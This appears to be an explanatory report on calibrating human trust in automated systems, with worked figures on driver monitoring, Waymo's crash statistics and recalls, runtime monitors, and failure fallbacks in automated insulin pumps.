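Questionnaires about trust measure only a person's attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure either, an experimenter has to record the system's advice, the person's response and the correct answer.

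The choice of automation also limits what an experiment can show. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) describes a driving-simulator study in which participants report their current level of trust. The automation never fails, but the participants don't know this. Every takeover is therefore unnecessary in hindsight, so the study can show under-reliance but not whether a driver would notice an error.

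A user needs to correct a system's errors and accept its correct outputs. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Its user corrects 8 of the 10 errors but also overrides 10 correct outputs and gets those cases wrong. That leaves 90 + 8 − 10 = 88 cases right, fewer than if the user had always followed the system. The table applies the same rates, 80% of errors corrected and 11% of correct outputs overridden, to other systems.

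| Cases the system gets right alone | Cases right with this user |
|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 86 |
| 90 of 100 | 88 |
| 98 of 100 | 89 |

The user improves the weak system by 16 cases and worsens the strong one by 9, but these counts treat all mistakes as equally serious. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the user of the 90% system causes 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 units of harm, while always following the system would cause 100. So a driver who sometimes brakes needlessly may still make an automated car safer.

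*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They still overrode correct advice in more trials (20.8% of the total, compared with 9.7% for wrong advice) because correct advice was three times as common.

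### Displaying uncertainty

Showing users a confidence level for each output is one way to calibrate their trust. A display that always reads "90% reliable" doesn't help the user choose which outputs to check. Suppose instead the system marks 80 of its 100 outputs as certain, with 2 errors among them, and 20 as uncertain, with 8 errors. A user who accepts the certain ones and decides the others alone, with 90% accuracy, gets 78 + 18 = 96 right. If the marks were unrelated to the errors, 8 of the errors would fall among the outputs marked certain, and the same user would get 72 + 18 = 90 right. Distribution shift can cause this, because a network may assign high confidence to its output for an input unlike anything in its training data.

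*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews experiments in cars that had conflicting results. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased drivers' trust and their awareness of the situation. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led drivers to take control sooner but trust the automation less. A third display, which used augmented reality to mark what the car had recognised in the scene, improved awareness but did not change trust or mental workload.

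Whether a rise or fall in trust is good depends on how reliable the car is. If the car was unreliable in the situations where Helldin and colleagues' bars showed uncertainty, the lower trust and earlier takeovers were desirable. To judge a display, an experimenter has to compare drivers' reliance on the car with its performance in the same situations.

Pedestrians may also need to know how sure a car is about giving way. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared explicitly displaying the car's confidence with conveying it through changes in how the car moved. The explicit display communicated uncertainty better, and pedestrians preferred it. They also viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence, so a car that displayed too much confidence might encourage people to step out when they shouldn't.

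AI advice can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They made more errors and felt more confident. Paying participants for accurate answers made them seek advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. If people who remotely assist driverless cars behave the same way, they may approve a doubtful path when they should keep the car stopped.

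### Feedback, warnings and practice

Bagchi and colleagues also recommend performance feedback, though they give no figures for its effect. How much a user can learn from feedback depends on how often the system errs and how soon the errors show. An insulin pump that forecasts glucose half an hour ahead every five minutes gives its wearer 288 forecasts a day to compare with later readings. If one in ten is badly wrong, the wearer can find out within days. If a car misses one stopped vehicle in 100,000, nearly all its drivers will see no misses. Their trust may keep growing although the car has not improved, so the manufacturer would have to supply failure records from the whole fleet.

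A warning that a system is near the limits of its competence can correct the driver's trust before a failure, but a car can't warn of a hazard it has missed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at night. The cars were using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Neither car braked, and according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the circumstances were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems.

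A car can detect conditions in which it is known to perform poorly, such as high speed at night, and warn the driver that it may not stop for stationary vehicles. This would make the driver's trust more specific. But a warning that appears on every night drive gives the driver little information about any particular moment, and drivers may learn to ignore it.

Simulator training for rare failures should also include plenty of correct operation, because a trainee who saw only failures might learn to override everything. An instructor can check for this by testing whether trainees reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more correct ones.

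### When alarms seem false

Frequent false alarms may lead people to switch a warning system off. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that monitors the driver for distraction and drowsiness. Among the 1,163 who had received a drowsiness warning in the previous 30 days, 81% said it had sounded at least once when they were alert, and only 12% said it had sounded when they were about to fall asleep.

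Drivers can be wrong about which alarms are false. Of those who felt they had received a distraction alert while attentive, 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is behaviour the system is meant to detect. Another 52% said they had been changing lanes. The system suspends distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so some of these drivers may not have been signalling.

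Most owners tolerated the alerts. About 87% drove with the system on for all or most trips, and 70% wanted it again. The 4% who had turned it off in their personal settings most often cited the number of alerts, then annoyance. Cox and colleagues point out that drivers who receive many alerts probably have the most to gain from the system. The survey cannot show how false alarms change a driver's response to a real one. Only 1.7% of the invited owners completed it, and most respondents were men over 60.

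Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now considers whether drivers would accept a driver monitoring system as well as how well it performs at detection. It drives each car on the road as part of its assessment, and under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), it may withhold points for a system that drivers would have serious trouble accepting.

### Estimating whether the driver is ready

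Bagchi and colleagues argue that trust must be mutual. Before a car hands over control, it should estimate whether the driver can take it. Driver-monitoring systems usually base this estimate on the driver's eyes and head.

Published accuracy figures can be very high. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on one standard image dataset and 97% on another. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes a webcam system that was right 92% of the time, with 6% false alarms and about 3% missed cases. Its developers tested it on ten people at a computer. Hands over the face caused many of the false alarms, and unusual head positions caused many of the misses.

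These figures don't show how well a system will work in a moving car. If the 99.6% accuracy is for single images, a system that classifies ten images a second would misjudge 144 an hour. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) stresses that a product has to combine images into stable alerts. The product must also cope with changing light, hidden faces and harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones.

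The causes of drowsiness also vary, and *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) warns that a detector trained on one set of experimental conditions may not recognise drowsiness with a different cause. Brain activity indicates drowsiness more accurately than other body signals, but the sensors that record it are too intrusive for ordinary driving and too sensitive to movement.

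The NTSB's investigation shows how a monitor can measure the eyes correctly and still misjudge the driver. BlueCruise gave its first alert after 5 seconds of continuous looking away from the road. In the last 5 seconds before a crash in San Antonio, the driver alternated between the central screen and the road:

| Looking at | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
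| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classified the driver as attentive. At 74.7 miles per hour, the car travelled about 13 metres during each of the longer road glances. If a 0.2-second glance always resets the timer, a driver could spend 96% of a trip looking away from the road, 4.9 seconds at a time, without triggering an alert.

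A monitor that added up glances over a longer period would have caught this pattern, since the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The NTSB notes that Euro NCAP already requires such a check for its top ratings. But better detection might not have been enough, because the driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and had gone back to the screen.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. An image shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight. Gaze alone also cannot show whether a driver who is watching the road is thinking about something else.

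The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. Its road safety regulator was still preparing a simulator study in June 2026 and invited comments on it until August 10, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### Explanations before, during and after an event

Before an event, an explanation helps a person decide whether to allow an action, as when Motional's cars send their proposed plan to remote assistants. During an event, an explanation has to support an immediate response, for example by identifying the sensor that has failed. Afterwards, it helps investigators find the cause. Bagchi and colleagues add that operators can use it to check whether a real threat or a sensor error caused a shutdown.

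Explaining a crash depends on what the vehicle recorded. The BlueCruise computer stored no data from the San Antonio crash and only the last 2 seconds before impact from the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

A wrong explanation can damage trust in a machine that is working well. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) varied the errors in an automated car's explanations while keeping its driving the same. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the participants' average score for confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with more serious ones. Participants also became less willing to rely on the car.

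Whether this loss of confidence is undertrust depends on the source of the error. If a car stops for a cyclist but announces a pedestrian, the fault may lie only in the software that writes the message, or the car may be unable to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians. The passenger would be right to worry about the second problem, but has no way of knowing which one caused the error.

### What a runtime monitor can report

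A runtime monitor avoids part of this problem by checking facts that engineers defined in advance. R2U2, one such monitor, takes in a stream of data and a set of requirements in a temporal logic whose operators all have time limits. According to its *Overview*, R2U2 outputs a stream of verdicts on whether each requirement holds. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that each verdict consists of a time and the value "true" or "false".

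Take the requirement that an insulin pump must stop delivery within 5 minutes of a command to suspend:

suspend → F[0,5] (delivery = 0)

Suppose the command comes at 8:00. If delivery reaches zero at 8:02, the monitor can immediately output (8:00, true). If the pump keeps running, the monitor can output (8:00, false) only after the 5 minutes have passed. A nurse who sees the second verdict knows which requirement the pump broke and when.

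Fixed rules determine the verdict from the data and the formula. Bagchi and colleagues say that engineers can verify the monitoring software rigorously and run it on board in real time. They list NASA's Robonaut2 robot and several small satellites among the systems that have used R2U2. They suggest using it for sanity checks, such as whether a sensor reading is within its possible range or a command had the expected effect in time.

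By contrast, a language model's account of why a neural network braked is not guaranteed to match the network's computation. It might mention a pedestrian when the network reacted to a shadow. R2U2 can establish that the car braked within 0.2 seconds of reporting an obstacle, provided that the recorded times are correct, but it also cannot explain why the network braked.

A monitor's verdict is also only as useful as the requirement it checks. A glucose sensor stuck at 140 mg/dL passes a range check, so the monitor will not detect the fault unless it also checks that the reading changes. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls writing the requirements the biggest obstacle to using such monitors. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, 2025) presents a tool that displays a requirement as a tree of smaller statements, so that users can check whether the requirement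 matches what they meant.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Bagchi and colleagues consider explanations essential to preventing both overtrust and undertrust. They cite research in which interactive explanations improved users' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. Several recent experiments with other kinds of explanation give reasons to doubt their view.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants received only the system's overall advice. Others also received separate advice based on each type of input, explanations in plain language, or both. The table compares the first group with those who received both.

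| | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Responded appropriately to the advice | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The result in the last row improved because participants followed both correct and incorrect advice more often, and most of the advice was correct. They hardly became better at telling good advice from bad, and always following the advice would have scored 75%. If participants had followed advice at the same rates but it had been right less than 47% of the time, the fuller version would have led to worse decisions. A system's accuracy could fall that low in conditions it was not trained for, which is when human correction is most needed.

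In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance mainly when the prediction was wrong, and did not meaningfully change the accuracy of people's decisions. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. The experiment started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word, so the delay would be longer in practice.

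Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When it added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Highlighting the relevant parts of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible text without examining its logic, and proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

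Time pressure also increases reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants assessing pathology samples moved from their own estimates towards an AI system's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This is a small increase; a participant who estimated 40% and received a suggestion of 60% would move to about 51% instead of 50%. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

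Extra time to deliberate does not necessarily help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to accept more wrong advice. The difference in acceptance was only a trend, but it suggests that people can spend the extra time convincing themselves that the system is right.

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if explanations help only when people have the time and means to check them. A remote assistant with half a minute can compare a car's account of a lane closure with the camera images, and an engineer can spend days comparing a monitor's verdicts with the recorded data. A tutor who reads a persuasive argument for a wrong answer has nothing comparable to check it against. A driver with two seconds has time only to check the road, so a mark on the hazard is likely to be more useful than a sentence about it.

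## Automated vehicles in service

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so the car has to handle its own failures. Waymo classifies its cars as level 4, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), so they should reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, without human help. After a failure, enough of the car's systems must still work to bring it to that stop.

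### Stopping without a driver

If the electronics of an ordinary car's brakes fail, the driver can still press the pedal. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so it needs a second braking unit, as well as a second way to steer, a second power supply and a second computer. The backup only has to last until the car has stopped. If a braking unit fails once in 100,000 hours and a stop takes 30 seconds, the chance that the second unit fails during a stop after the first has failed is about 1 in 12 million.

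That figure assumes the second unit was working when the first one failed. A backup that the car never uses can fail without anyone noticing. If the car tests it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken averages 500/100,000, or 1 in 200. Testing it every 10 hours cuts the chance to 1 in 20,000. Frequent self-tests therefore matter far more than the backup's reliability during the stop.

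The car also has to choose where to stop, and the best place depends on what still works.

| Fallback | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind, a blocked road |
| Pull over to the roadside | Brakes, steering and an accurate model of the space around the car | An error in that model |
| Drive on slowly to a safer place | Nearly everything | A second failure on the way |

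Some failures reduce a function without removing it. Bagchi and colleagues describe perception software that reconfigures itself when the scene becomes complex or other programs compete for computing power, such as LiteReconfig for two-dimensional images and Agile3D for three-dimensional data. With such software, a car that has lost some computing power could use a coarser model of the road to pull over, which is usually safer than stopping in a fast lane.

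### When the fallback acts on a wrong estimate

An automated car chooses its fallback based on its estimate of the situation, so a correctly executed fallback can still cause harm if that estimate is wrong. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian but hits them, and they end up underneath it, where its cameras and lidar cannot detect them. If the software classifies the impact as a glancing blow from another vehicle, the car may pull over to clear the lane and drag the pedestrian along the road.

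The rule for acting under uncertain sensor readings helps here, which is to choose a command that is safe in every state that remains possible. Duplicate brakes and computers don't help, because nothing has broken. If a pedestrian was in front of the car just before the impact and no sensor shows where they are now, the car has to allow for the possibility that they are underneath. Staying still blocks the lane and risks a collision from behind, but moving could drag a trapped person. Suppose the chance that someone is trapped is 1 in 100, and dragging them would be 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane. Moving then carries ten times the expected harm of staying.

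The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examines what cars do after an impact as well as before it. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time and how Waymo responded after the impact.

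### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The table shows this comparison, and some of its counts were calculated from the published reductions. The last column is based on the type of Poisson interval that Waymo uses for crash rates, which allows for chance variation in a small count. The calculation treats the human figure as exact.

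| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

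These reductions are too large to be due to chance. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it.

The human figures are less certain than the intervals suggest. Waymo takes them from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

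Another decision is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver normally involves only one Waymo vehicle. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing a driverless fleet with the crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

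The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It counted only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

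The two comparisons rank the cities differently. IIHS found the smallest clear advantage in San Francisco, where Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%, compared with 84% in Austin and 71% in Phoenix.

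The outcomes and years differ, but the baselines probably matter too. In Waymo's data, the company's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the variation in the reductions therefore comes from the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Waymo has an overall advantage under both methods, but the reductions by city don't reliably show where its cars drive best.

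Critics also question using the average driver as the standard. Some argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that this comparison shows how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers in modern cars had half the average injury crash rate, which is only an assumption, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 64%, which would still be a large advantage.

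A claim about deaths needs more data. Waymo's total mileage is slightly less than the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

### What an average leaves out

These statistics count only collisions. The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco's power outage could have delayed an ambulance without affecting their crash rate. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

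Miles are also the wrong unit for events that affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose a fleet has been through three city-wide blackouts without a serious crash. That is only three trials, even if its cars drove 300 million miles in between. The chance of a serious crash in the next blackout could still be as high as 63%, by the exact form of the 3/n rule (the approximation is poor when n is this small). A low average crash rate per mile is good evidence that the cars handle everyday hazards, but very weak evidence that they would handle an earthquake.

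Monitoring is also hard to sustain as fleets grow. Federal rules require companies to report any contact with a vehicle, person or property, and Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes reported in six months. Many of these were trivial. In 41% of the reported collisions that Waymo analysed, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. IIHS researchers had to classify written crash accounts to find the comparable crashes, a method that will become impractical as the number of crashes grows. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer on a limited scale but that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

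### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus, or began to stop, and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated August 20.

Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. The failure came from combining it with the new predictions, which is why testing a changed component by itself is not enough.

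All 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect. A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers the children on one route, but a fleet repeats the mistake wherever it operates. Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage but works poorly for rare errors. A defect that appears once in 5,000 days of driving by one car would appear about four times a week in a fleet of 3,000 cars, but only once every 50 days on average in a trial with 100 cars.

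The same central control makes correction fast once engineers know the cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| September 22 | First known incident, which Waymo's monitoring later identifies |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on an urgent correction |
| November 5–17 | All affected cars receive it |
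| December 1 | The Austin school district records another incident |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo began updating the fleet 44 days after the first known incident and finished 12 days later. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions. The cars already had the new software by the time of the recall, but the recall put the defect and the correction on record, so the regulator could later check whether the correction had worked.

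Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBT News.

On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

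The November update addressed a wrong priority in the software but could not prevent a human assistant from giving a wrong answer. A stricter design would keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect a stop arm, regardless of the assistant's advice. Waiting needlessly behind a parked bus would delay the car by a few minutes, whereas wrongly proceeding could kill a child. But this rule works only if the car can recognise the stop arm, and this car's question to the assistant suggests that it had not done so with confidence.

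On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will investigate what caused these later incidents, and it is not yet clear how many came from the original defect, remote assistance or something else.

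Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because a camera or a police officer must record a violation before a citation can be issued, and the first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to one. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car behaved correctly. If cars had been passing 1 stopped bus in 500 before the update, 300 encounters without a violation afterwards would be weak evidence of improvement, because there would be a 55% chance of that result even if the rate had not changed. It would take about 1,500 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

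### Restricting the fleet until a repair is ready

Engineers can't always correct software within weeks. In two other recalls, Waymo limited where its cars drove while it worked on a repair. Such a limit does for a whole fleet what a backup controller with reduced function does for one vehicle.

The first recall concerned how cars responded to flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to cross. By April 20, 2026, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps in all affected cars. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development. The interim limits depend on accurate weather information, and they may not help if a burst water main floods a road on a dry day.

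The second recall, filed in July 2026, concerned construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA (2026), cars could enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed, either because they failed to recognise it or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus defect, in which the car prioritised keeping out of another vehicle's way, a reasonable goal, over a more important one. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed new software.

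Restrictions like these limit the service to keep it safe, and they take effect before anyone fully understands the defect. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, which would have kept the cars away from most school buses at the busiest times, including after the November update, when Waymo believed it had solved the problem.

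## Automated insulin delivery and other medical devices

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, who don't have to know how the car works, people who wear an automated insulin pump have to help run it. They enter their meals, change its parts every few days and take over when it fails, sometimes in the middle of the night.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates insulin doses, and a pump delivers them through a thin tube. Some of this is background insulin, which the body needs even without food. Larger doses, called boluses, cover meals and correct high glucose.

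### Slow insulin and meal announcements

Rapid-acting insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, but a sugary meal can raise glucose within half an hour. An algorithm that responds only after glucose rises doses too late. If it gives a large dose to catch up, much of that insulin will still be active after the body has absorbed the meal, and the pump can't remove it. Most systems therefore rely on the wearer to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrates.

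A wrong meal announcement can do a lot of harm. Suppose a wearer needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Announcing a 60-gram meal triggers a 6-unit bolus, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL if the wearer then doesn't eat. Suspending background insulin would offset only part of this, so the wearer would have to eat. Forgetting to announce a meal leads to high glucose instead, which is usually less urgent.

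Automation seems to help most at night, when there are few meals to announce. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of trials of one commercial system, found that the system increased the share of time people spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL by 14.7 percentage points at night and 7.6 by day. These figures come from only three trials with 301 patients, and their confidence intervals overlap.

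### How long a pump can safely stop

Suspending insulin is the pump's main defence against low glucose. To see how long it works, suppose a wearer needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour. Let I be the active insulin in units, G the glucose in mg/dL and d the delivery in units per hour. A simplified model is

rate of change of I = d − I/2

rate of change of G = 50 · (1 − I/2)

Glucose is steady when 2 units of insulin are active. Suppose glucose is 100 and 3 units are active. The table shows glucose under three responses.

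| Hours | Delivery continues at 1 unit per hour | Delivery stops for 1 hour, then resumes | Delivery stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 68 | 95 | 105 |
| 4 | 57 | 98 | 170 |
| 8 | 51 | 100 | 353 |

Stopping delivery for an hour withholds exactly the one excess unit. If delivery stays off, almost no active insulin is left after eight hours. The body then burns fat for energy and produces acids called ketones, which can build up and cause life-threatening diabetic ketoacidosis. Pump users are especially at risk because they normally take no long-acting insulin.

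A stopped pump is therefore a minimal risk condition only for a limited time. A car stopped safely on the shoulder can wait for a technician, but when a pump stops, someone must restore insulin within hours.

### A false glucose reading

If a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high and the algorithm holds the reading at a target of 110 mg/dL, the wearer's true glucose will settle near 70, or near 150 if the sensor reads 40 too low. The display shows a steady 110 in both cases, so an on-target reading does not prove that the sensor is accurate.

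Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors have read too high and others too low. A 2024 notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, concerned false high readings and warned of seizures, coma and death from low glucose. In November 2025, Abbott told customers about other sensors that read too low. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, such readings could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. An automated pump could withhold insulin in response to the same readings.

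The main sign of a false reading is that the number doesn't match how the wearer feels. The fallback is to test a drop of fingertip blood with a separate meter, which the FDA recommends whenever readings don't match symptoms or expectations. The meter is an independent reference, like the landmark cameras that corrected the drones' satellite positions. But someone has to decide to use it, and a sleeping wearer doesn't notice symptoms. An alarm based on the false reading may not sound either.

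### A blocked or leaking line

If the pump's tube blocks or leaks, the glucose sensor still reads correctly, but less insulin reaches the patient than the software ordered. The software may continue to count the undelivered insulin as active, so it predicts that glucose will fall when it is about to rise.

In the model above, if a wearer whose glucose is steady at 110 suddenly loses all insulin delivery, glucose rises slowly at first, to 121 after one hour and 147 after two, then to 182 after three and 224 after four. A residual test would detect little in the first hour. Later, the rise could look like an unannounced meal, but a correction bolus eventually lowers glucose after a meal and does nothing if the insulin leaks out.

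In 2026 Insulet recalled some of its Omnipod 5 pods, small insulin pumps worn on the skin, because tears in their internal tubing let insulin leak inside the pod. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warned that a leak might not trigger any alarm. High glucose could trigger an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, but *PSUR report*, which reproduces recall records, explains that this alert responds to persistent high glucose and to limits on automated dosing, not to the leak itself.

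A second Omnipod recall that year involved tears in the tube just above the skin. The wearer might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, according to another *Insulin Pump Recall* notice from the FDA. Software would need a camera or a pressure sensor to get the same information.

Sending more insulin through a leaking tube may not help, and stopping delivery would make the insulin shortage worse. The fallback is to replace the pod or tube and, if necessary, inject insulin with a pen or syringe. Wearers can test for ketones to see whether the shortage has become dangerous.

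### A lost connection

The sensor usually sends its readings to the pump by radio. If they stop arriving, the algorithm can forecast glucose, but the forecast soon becomes unreliable because meals and exercise are hard to predict.

Repeating the last command after the connection fails would be dangerous. If the pump was delivering 3 units an hour to correct high glucose and the wearer now needs only 1, each hour would add 2 surplus units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. If the pump had suspended delivery before the failure, repeating that command would eventually cause ketoacidosis. The usual fallback is a background rate that the wearer and a clinician have set in advance. The wearer can then check glucose with a meter and give boluses manually.

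The preset rate suits an ordinary day and may be wrong on others, for example after hard exercise. The pump should also alert the wearer, because they no longer have automatic protection against low glucose.

Some pumps have stopped delivering insulin because of software faults. Tandem's Mobi pump uses a vibrating motor to alert its wearer. According to ItsRecalled, which reproduces FDA records, a software error could falsely report that this motor had failed, and the pump would then stop insulin delivery, end the glucose sensor session and cut off data to the phone app. The wearer would lose both the insulin and the glucose readings that would have revealed its absence, although stopping delivery makes sense if a pump can no longer warn its wearer of an overdose.

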